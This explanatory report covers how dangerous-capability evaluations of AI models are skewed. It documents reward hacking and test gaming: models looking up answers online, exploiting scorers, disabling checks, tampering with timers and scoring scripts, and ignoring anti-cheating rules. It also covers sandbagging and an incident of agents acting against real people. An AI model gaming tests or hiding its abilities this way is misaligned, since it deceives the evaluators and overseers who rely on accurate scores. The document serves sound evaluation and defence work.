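# How dangerous-capability evaluations get inflated or deflated by task shortcuts

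## What dangerous-capability evaluations decide and how their scores go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own. The results help determine who gets access to a model and which safeguards apply to it.

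*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts a model's skill as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor's credible path to harm. A high score on a hard task does not by itself show this. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but not supply the centrifuges, so the explanation may matter to a state with a civilian nuclear industry but hardly at all to a lone individual.

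### What evaluators test

Most of the testing covers four areas. In cybersecurity, evaluators measure whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two levels of concern. The first is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. The second is a model that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to make a novel one. In AI research, the concern is that a model could automate or greatly speed up the building of better models. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. The fourth area is autonomy, which UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier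 AI systems* (2024) describes as whether a system can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest format to mark because a program can do it instantly, but a model can guess the answers. Some designers make guessing harder. For example, a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio gives credit only if a response selects every true statement from a list of four to ten and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on it.

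Capture-the-flag challenges come from hacking competitions. The designers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, read the results and try again. Much of the format's appeal is that the flag is easy to check.

In long agent tasks, the model receives a goal, tools and a large computing budget, and may work for many hours. Some evaluators summarize the results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that they estimate the model completes half the time.

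Evaluators back up automated tests with slower methods. Experts probe a model by hand, and uplift studies compare people who have AI assistance with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. UK AISI uses automated results to indicate where these studies are needed, and warns against basing strong claims on those results alone.

### From one score to a safeguard

One result from the Astra tests shows how a task leads to a decision. OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers gain through practice and seldom publish. The scorer, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, only has to check the chosen option against an answer key. Astra got 63.33%, or 38 of the 60. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, the score that experts reach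 if their most common response to each question counts as their answer.

Astra's raw score therefore fell short. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions or had given only partial, cautious replies. When OpenAI counted all of these responses as correct, the score rose to 90% (54 questions) and passed the mark.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards, and the 80% mark is not one. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is about whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and OpenAI uses four tests to help it judge this. Astra passed the 80% mark on three of them after the adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High and kept the matching safeguards in place: refusal training, automated systems that scan conversations and block dangerous answers,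 account bans, and a separate access programme for vetted biologists. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent evaluation group METR, finds that most developers likewise compare evaluation results with a threshold.

The adjustment counted 16 refused questions as correct, and Astra needed 10 of them to reach 80%. If Astra had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 52 of 60, or 87%. Blind guessing among four options would have added about four correct answers, for a score of 70%. The adjusted 90% is therefore a ceiling, and the true figure could be above or below 80%. OpenAI points out that a model that refuses more also gets a higher adjusted score. It attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported results mostly to safety training and not to new ability.

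### How a score departs from ability

A shortcut is any way to pass a task without the ability that the task's designers want to measure, such as guessing. Cheating means taking a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating by its effect on the validity of the measurement. NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, states explicitly that the evaluator's intent matters here, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

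Cheating inflates scores in two main ways. The model can find a leaked answer in its training data, on the internet or in the test's own files. It can also use an environment exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw in the test's software or scorer to get credit without solving the task, for instance by crashing a server that the model was supposed to break into. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past records and found that successes through cheating made up between 0.1% and 4.8% of attempts, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. These figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

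Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, have long known that systems find loopholes in their tasks, and they call this reward hacking. For years it was mainly a problem in training. It became a measurement problem once developers used reinforcement learning heavily on language models and evaluators let those models run code and browse the web. On a multiple-choice test, a model may remember or guess the answer, but a model with a command line can also search for the answer or edit the file that checks it.

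Other errors push scores down. Refusal is the most visible, because developers train models to decline the requests that these tests contain. In a soft refusal, the model avoids or abandons the task without openly declining, and a scorer will usually record an ordinary failure. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or safeguards. But Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks.

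Weak elicitation is harder to see. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw, and notes that scores on other benchmarks have kept rising while the underlying model stayed the same. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. The paper argues that a capability claim that omits the set-up describes only a testing configuration.

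The last way scores go wrong is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do this strategically, to hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also lists more mundane causes. Training against refusals may remove only the open ones and leave hidden underperformance, and a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may have a similar result.

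Some faults can either inflate or deflate a score. Weak elicitation understates a model's ability, but tuning prompts on the tasks that later count towards the score overstates it, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. Scorers also err in both directions. Anthropic reports that on one test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening by synthesis companies, the automatic scoring may reject workable approaches and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus.

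An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks.

| What happened | Attempts | Scorer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task as its designers intended | 30 | Pass |
| Found a leaked answer | 8 | Pass |
| Used an environment exploit | 4 | Pass |
| Refused, openly or softly | 14 | Fail |
| Ran out of computing budget | 10 | Fail |
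| Made a full attempt and failed | 34 | Fail |

To learn what produced a score of 42%, evaluators have to read the transcripts, which are the full records of the model's messages, reasoning and actions. When there are many attempts, they often use a monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspected cheating or underperformance.

Suppose they then close the leaks and exploits, switch to a helpful-only model, raise the budget and rerun the 36 doubtful attempts. The model now properly solves 3 of the 12 it had passed by a shortcut, and 16 of the 24 in which it had refused or run out of budget. The corrected score is 30 + 3 + 16 = 49%. Shortcuts had added 9 points, while refusals and exhausted budgets had removed 16, so the original score was 7 points too low. If the threshold for concern were 45%, the correction would move the model from below it to above it.

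Correcting only for cheating would have made the score less accurate, lowering it to 33%, which is 16 points below the corrected figure instead of 7. If only 9 of the 24 stalled attempts had succeeded, the errors would have cancelled out and 42% would have been right by luck. Even then, the score might misrepresent which tasks the model can do. Leaked answers tend to exist for older, published challenges, while refusals will probably fall on the most plainly harmful ones, which may matter most to the decision.

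The table also has a blind spot. A well-hidden case of sandbagging would sit in its last row, among the full attempts that failed.

### Which error does the damage

An inflated score can lead to restrictions that a model does not warrant, and those restrictions can block legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit under its standard safeguards and 92% under the access programme for vetted defenders. Defenders use such exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. If the model had been too weak to threaten anyone, the safeguards would have blocked this work without preventing any harm.

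Inflated scores can also hide danger, because developers judge new models partly against old ones. An older model might score 60% on a test, with 20 of those points from leaked answers, while a newer one scores 60% without any shortcuts. The newer model then looks no more capable than one already on the market, though the older model would have scored only 40% without the leaked answers. NIST also points out that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions.

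Deflation is the more direct hazard because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. Under UK AISI's tiered approach, worrying or surprising results from quick automated tests trigger slower expert work, so a falsely low score at the first stage may also prevent that work from happening. A developer cannot add controls to a model after publishing its weights, so *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls for thorough elicitation before any such release.

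How much each error matters depends on what the evaluators want to conclude. In a rule-out test, a term Anthropic used in its August 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.1, failure is supposed to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In a rule-in test, success is supposed to show that the model has it. Deflation undermines a rule-out test because the failures no longer show inability, and inflation undermines a rule-in test because the successes no longer show ability. The other two combinations do less harm. An inflated score on a rule-out test keeps evaluators from ruling out a danger they might have dismissed, and a deflated score on a rule-in test is inconclusive.

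*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on "inability arguments", which use tests to rule out a dangerous capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such an argument needs. Testers first work out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. They then devise proxy tasks that the model could do if it were able to carry out those plans, and show that it fails them even after being trained on them. The argument also assumes that this training reliably brings out the ability if the model has it, that the model will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the testers are about as inventive as the people they are guarding against. If the model fails a proxy task because it refused or because the testers used too little compute, the failure does not show that it lacks the ability.

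Ruling out a dangerous capability also requires enough attempts. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats a rule-out as a one-sided hypothesis test and finds that several widely cited negative results rest on too few attempts for the policy claims attached to them. Excluding a success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 independent failures in a row, and a refused attempt should not count as one of them.

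Researchers disagree about how much reassurance a failed test provides. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. The second claim is hard to dispute, but the first holds only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators have no principled way to know this, because no method tells them when they have elicited everything a model can do. The paper considers the problem smaller for misuse, where only the abilities that people can draw out of a model matter. A determined evaluator can at least approximate what a determined criminal would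 draw out. The paper sees a worse problem for a system acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester had found.

A developer may act because it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, well before it can show that the model has it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", OpenAI's top level of cyber capability. It tightened security and paused some internal work on that basis alone. It reported that Astra had reached the level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Astra had by then achieved a perfect score on a public exploit benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that answers had leaked and did not base its finding on that score. It built a new test from recently disclosed flaws and had experts supervise Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system.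 In those attacks, Astra found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities, so no published solution could have helped it.

The 90% score on the tacit-knowledge test belongs to the first kind of reasoning. Counting every refusal as a success is a sensible way to avoid clearing a model too early. But the score would be weak proof that Astra has the knowledge, since 16 of the 54 questions marked correct are ones the model never properly answered.

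## Removing leaked and guessable answers

A model can answer a question correctly without having the ability being tested if it saw the answer in training, found it while taking the test, or guessed it from the wording of the options. These problems need separate remedies, because cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers, and a new question can still have one option that looks obviously right.

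Many evaluators rely on a private test set, whose questions they never publish. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which remedies fail to stop them, and concludes that a private set stops only the most direct kind, in which the test questions themselves enter the training data. The model may still have trained on the papers the question writers used, news of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or so many similar questions that it has learned the pattern. Keeping the questions private also doesn't help if the test's own files contain the answer.

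### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages that include published tests. GPT-3's developers flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). The paper adds that people copy new benchmarks into other repositories and forums so quickly that even benchmarks with restricted access may end up in the training data.

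The simplest way to detect leaked test questions is to search the training data for passages that overlap with the test. For most leading models, only the developer can do that, and the search misses reworded questions. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level.

Outsiders can try to make the model reproduce the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software, and OpenAI had used it to track coding ability under its safety framework. For each bug, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem description, the original human fix and the tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the task. One judge model graded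 how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

A model that can recite benchmark material has been exposed to it, but the recitation doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score. OpenAI's best clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model correctly recalled in its reasoning which software release had introduced it. If all 31 successes came from exposure, they would account for about 6 percentage points of the score. Failure to recite the material is much weaker evidence that a model wasn't exposed, since the model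 may remember enough to help it without being able to quote anything.

Evaluators can also check for leaks by comparing dates. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of breaking into computer systems, compares the date each software flaw became public with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and looks at whether models do better on tasks built around the older flaws. A large gap would suggest that models had memorized answers, although older flaws might also be easier. The cutoff dates come from developers and outsiders can't verify them, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report contamination as "unknown" and give the reason. They audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and found that only 5% fully reported what had been done about direct leaks into training data.

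Whether prior exposure to an answer counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that learned a fact about a virus from a published paper knows that fact, so a test of knowledge should give it credit. But if a troubleshooting test adapts a published case, the model may recall how the case ended without being able to diagnose a new one. Angulo and colleagues consider this problem endemic in expert fields, including cybersecurity, because question writers need documented answers.

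To keep published tests out of training data, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find a document and filter it out. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation, and the filter will miss any copy posted without the marker. Original tasks that experts write and keep private offer stronger protection, but OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive.

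Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them. Publishing transcripts would let outsiders look for cheating but would also expose the questions. CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest.

Designers can also change the names and numbers in a question or add an irrelevant clause. If a model's score then drops, the model was probably relying on a familiar pattern. Angulo and colleagues advise choosing the changes before scoring, then reporting the results for both versions. Such changes are easy to make in arithmetic problems but harder in biology, where swapping one virus for another may change the correct answer.

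### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can look up an answer that it never saw in training, even if the test is newer than the model. Cybench is a set of 40 past capture-the-flag challenges, and competitors and organisers have posted solutions to many of them online. In its own Cybench records, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the web, and one where o3 did. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for the letters that open every flag in that competition, and submitted the match. CAISI found no such successes among the other models it had tested, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

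Agents can sometimes find leaked answers without the internet. CAISI also discovered that a task's configuration file accidentally included a Cybench solution string, and that agents had found it.

SWE-bench Verified has a different weakness. Its bugs come from real software, so later versions of that software contain the fixes. CAISI gave models internet access so they could install the packages they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code and then passed. It could do this by fetching the latest code from GitHub or by installing the latest release and reading the source. Opus 4 looked at later changes in the project's history, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the fix for the bug it was assigned.

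Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified involved successful lookups, averaged across all the models tested. For o3 alone, the SWE-bench Verified figure is 0.4%.

Later agents cheated far more often. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with dedicated web search tools on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges. Each task ran under three sets of instructions: no rule against cheating, a plain request to solve the challenge legitimately, and a warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The study counted both web searches for solutions and attempts to read the flag from the test's own files as cheating. A pass was clean if the transcript showed neither.

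| Instructions | Attempts with any cheating | Pass rate | Clean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Plain request | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Warning of failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without a rule, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, or about 15% of all attempts, compared with CAISI's 0.3%. Newer models and better search tools probably explain part of the difference. CAISI also counted more strictly, including only solutions it had confirmed were due to cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of it.

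The paper's own results suggest that much of the gap between 41.5% and 26.1%, which it treats as inflation, was real ability. Without instructions to solve the tasks legitimately, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23, only 8 of them cleanly. When given those instructions, it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean passes to 9. Unless the audit missed a lot of better-hidden cheating, these models had looked up many answers they could have found on their own. Discarding the tainted passes without rerunning those tasks would have given Opus 4.8 a score of 35%, when it could solve 87% of the tasks. Each model had only one attempt per task under each set of instructions, so the figures for single models are rough.

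Question-and-answer tests leak in the same way when a model can search the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test, with answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. Blocking the site cut accuracy on those questions by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole test changes by less than half a percentage point.

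Blocking one site leaves copies on other sites available, though. Han and colleagues also tried limiting searches to pages from before the test's release, assuming that no question should require anything newer. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search, so most of the benefit came from older pages. The filter relies on the dates attached to web pages, and some pages have none.

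Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites, forums and question banks. They had an AI judge read each page that an agent retrieved and decide whether it contained the answer. On one medical test, every leak the judge flagged was real, but the judge missed about one in six of the leaks human reviewers found. On MedMCQA, an older medical test, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another test. Han and colleagues had found that Google's agent almost never retrieved anything from Hugging Face, so checking a single site can miss many leaks.

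Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated an agent's scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search results included no suspicious sites (20.8%). The gap measures inflation only if both groups of questions were equally hard. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may come from partial hints or from differences in difficulty.

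### How much internet to allow

After its review, CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline but to let models in cyber tests install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. Most of the internet use CAISI had seen was for installing packages, though models in the cyber tests had also consulted documentation and FactorDB, a database of factored numbers that helps with some code-breaking challenges. The stricter rule for coding makes sense because models could get answers through the package manager on SWE-bench Verified. A cyber test built on known flaws might have the same weakness if a model can install the patched version of the software and compare it with the old one.

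These limits make the tests less realistic. A real attacker can read technical blogs, download tools and look up how other people exploited a similar flaw. A model that fails without those resources might succeed with them, which weakens a rule-out test. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full access is the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability.

One compromise is to let models research methods but not search for the answer. Kouremetis and colleagues allowed searches about a general type of attack but counted searches for the named competition's write-ups as cheating. CAISI found that its instructions had not made this distinction clear. It had not told models that looking up Cybench solutions was forbidden, and its rule on another test was broad enough to forbid downloading the target's source code, which human researchers do routinely. CAISI has since rewritten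 both instructions.

Rules like these take almost no effort to add, but some models ignore them. Even after the warning of automatic failure, eight of the 22 models passed at least one task by cheating. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a safeguard, since the result would then depend on whether the tested model obeys them. They ask evaluators to record, for each run, whether the model had network access, whether anyone had removed answers from the test files, and whether anyone had reviewed the transcripts. A benchmark's designers can't confirm these details in advance because they depend on how each evaluator runs the test.

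Evaluators who need a realistic upper limit can combine open internet access with unpublished tasks, which have no write-ups to find. This costs more and can put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which agents with open internet access, and with some safety filters off, took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

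### Questions that give themselves away

An evaluator can test whether a multiple-choice test is guessable by hiding the questions and showing the model only the answer options. With four options, random guessing gets 25% right on average. A higher score means the options help the model choose.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of four-option questions that researchers use to estimate hazardous knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of them, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually right. The researchers also gave the questions to a small model, Gemma 2B, with the options in all 24 possible orders, and it answered 172 correctly in every order. It still did so for 39 of those (23%) when the researchers removed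 the question text and left only the options.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the hidden-question test on three larger models, which scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose the right option on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. Three models guessing independently at random would all have been right on about 20. The highest score probably isn't due to memorisation, because that model's reported training data ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out in March 2024. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest option would score 46%, slightly more than the earlier estimate, though the two teams may have measured length differently.

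O'Brien and colleagues then made two filtered versions. One drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. The other scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions such as "Which of the following is the most...", so the researchers removed 197 such questions and kept 1,076. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 72.4% on the original test, 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% in the version without visible options.

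Filtering out a third of the questions widens the margin of error by about a fifth. It may also remove questions that the model really could answer. One of the 405 asks what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses. Only one option describes copying the virus's RNA, so a model that knows some virology could work out both the question and the answer from the options alone. In a rule-out test, dropping such questions could make a knowledgeable model look safer than it is. Reporting the full and filtered scores together would guard against this.

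It is better to avoid the cues when writing the test. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 new biology questions, told it which letter the correct answer should have, and asked it not to make that answer the longest. But in *RippleBench* (2025), a much larger set generated from WMDP-Bio topics, the correct answer is C in 44.1% of questions and B in 37.6%, so a model that always picks C beats chance by 19 points. The bias doesn't affect the paper's main use of the set, which is to compare models before and after training them to forget something.

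WMDP's cybersecurity questions have similar flaws. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them after training a model to forget the subject and then attacking it to recover the knowledge. The attack raised accuracy on 21 questions, and the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of these, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but the wording of some questions gives away the answer. One asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length.

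Evaluators still use the unfiltered test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of the coding model CWM, reports that CWM scored 78.1% on the full set of 1,273 biology questions, against 83.2% to 86.4% for three other models. The cues probably helped all four models, so the report's conclusion that CWM is no more capable in this area than similar open models is fairly safe. But the 78.1% doesn't show how much hazardous biology CWM knows.

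### Estimating knowledge from a guessable test

The cues can matter a lot. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test, and 45% when the evaluator hides the questions.

The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model either answers a question correctly without guessing or picks one of the four options at random. If it answers a share *k* of the questions without guessing, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 0.70 therefore gives *k* = 0.60.

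The hidden-question score suggests that the guesses weren't random. By the same formula, a score of 45% means that cues reveal the answers to about 27% of the questions and the model guesses blindly on the rest. On a test of 100 questions, the model would get those 27 right whatever it knew, so it needs 43 correct answers from the other 73 to reach 70. It would get them by knowing 33 and guessing on the remaining 40, with 10 right by chance. It therefore knows about 45% of the 73. A quicker way to calculate this is to subtract the hidden-question score from the normal score and divide by one minus the hidden-question score, which gives 0.25/0.55 ≈ 0.45.

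This assumes that the cues work just as well when the model can see the question, that the model guesses at random when it has neither knowledge nor a cue, and that it tries equally hard whether or not it can see the question. It also assumes that the hidden-question score comes from cues alone, not from memorised questions or from real knowledge of the kind in the influenza example.

The 45% also describes only the 73 questions without cues. If the model knew none of the other 27, it would know 33% of the whole test. If it knew all of them, it would know 60%, the same figure the simple correction gave. Extending the 45% to the whole test assumes that the questions with cues are no easier or harder than the rest.

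Llama 3.1 8B got 89% of the 405 guessable questions right, so even strong cues don't work every time. If we correct its scores only for random guessing, it knows the answers to roughly 63% of the full WMDP-Bio and 53% of the 868 filtered questions. Some of that 53% may still come from cues, because a question stayed in the filtered set if even one of the three models failed to guess it.

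## Closing exploits in the test environment and the scorer

A scorer checks for a result that a program can detect, such as a new file on a server or a set of passing software tests, and evaluators treat that result as a proxy for an ability the scorer can't observe directly. A model that produces the result some other way gets credit for an ability it hasn't shown. Keeping questions private and blocking websites doesn't prevent this, because the model doesn't need anyone else's answer.

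### A server that went down for the wrong reason

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can attack web software through a known flaw. Each task specifies one flaw from the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The model has to write an attack that uses this flaw to cause a particular effect on a target server, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive. The scorer repeatedly checks the server for that effect, but in the version CAISI ran, it didn't check how the model had caused the effect.

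CAISI searched its records for 15 of these tasks and found at least five models that had passed some of them without using the named flaw: Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o. One task required a specially written request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a pass. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so those tasks were probably at fault rather than a quirk of one model. CAISI confirmed three other kinds of successful cheating in its records, each in at most about 0.3% of attempts, so the 4.8% at the top of its range must come from CVE-Bench.

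Overloading a server takes little skill, so GPT-4o's pass is no evidence that it can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. A pass would be harder to judge if a model had caused the same effect through a different, genuine vulnerability. That would break the terms of the task but still show real hacking ability, and an evaluator who only recorded a failure would discard evidence that matters to a rule-out test.

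Passing the tests in a coding benchmark also doesn't guarantee that the bug is fixed. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that clearly would not have fixed it. In one task, a built-in check was failing because of duplicate entries. The task description suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check.

CAISI saw far more attempts to cheat than successes. Every model it examined tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. These failures are still a warning, because a scorer with slightly weaker protection would have passed some of them.

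*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks and found relative errors of up to 100%, enough to double a score. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang explain that CVE-Bench's developers revised their tasks using the 2025 paper's checklist for benchmark designers. They wanted to block shortcuts and credit legitimate attacks that the old scorer had missed.

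### METR's 2025 results on AI research tasks

METR had reported the problem on a larger scale a few months before CAISI. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists largely of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time.

In one run, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated, and interfered with the timer so that the work seemed to take almost no time. A single run like this could distort an average on RE-Bench, where scores can go far above 1. HCAST caps each score at 1, so a cheated run there adds at most one pass.

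METR suspected that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench than on other tasks because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, so METR couldn't isolate the cause. METR's counts of cheating may be far too low. When it tried two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

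Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain all of this. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. On the task where METR tried this, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs.

### Hardening a test before a model takes it

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. Suppose a model has to copy a file without setting off an alarm, and the scorer checks only whether the alarm went off. An idle agent passes, and the evaluators learn that they forgot to check for the copied file. They should also run a known correct solution, which ought to pass.

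An idle agent can also show how much a score varies without tampering. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran one 960 times on machine-learning tasks to test the cheating detectors in *RewardHackingAgents*. The detectors never raised a false alarm. But in 11 of the 240 runs with no protection on the scorer or the data, the reported score differed from a trusted reference score even though the agent had changed nothing, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove tampering.

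Next, the evaluators should attack the scorer themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues automated this in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) with a coding agent called BenchJack. It maps how a benchmark awards points, looks for flaws and writes an attack that scores as highly as possible without solving any task. The attack can use only the information and actions a model has during a normal run.

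BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw can invalidate the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made the tests pass regardless of what the model had done.

These benchmarks test general skills such as coding and web browsing, not dangerous capabilities. The results also show how high a score deliberate cheating could produce, which is very different from how much models have actually cheated. CAISI confirmed only seven cheated passes on SWE-bench Verified across five models.

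One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones when the researchers ran it again. Only four of the ten repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. The researchers then put the four benchmarks with more secure designs through three rounds of attack and repair. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on two.

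Zero here means that BenchJack could find no further attack. The attacker and the repairer are both built on Claude Code, so a different or stronger model might still find one. Repairs can also cause legitimate solutions to fail, so it is worth rerunning known correct solutions after each round.

### Moving the scorer out of reach

The benchmarks that were hard to repair had a basic design fault: the scorer ran in the same environment as the agent, or relied on output that the agent could change. SWE-bench Verified restores its original test files before scoring, which undid the edits that CAISI caught models making. BenchJack got around this by adding a new file, which the restoration left in place. It is safer to take only the agent's finished work and score it on a separate machine.

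Atinafu and Cohen measured the effect of protecting the scorer. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images, and let them edit the files in their workspace, including the script that calculated the score. The agents altered the scoring in half of the runs, though nobody had told them to cheat. When the researchers instead calculated the score with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace, no tampering succeeded. Median running time rose by about 25% to 31%, compared with about 2% for the idle agent under full protection.

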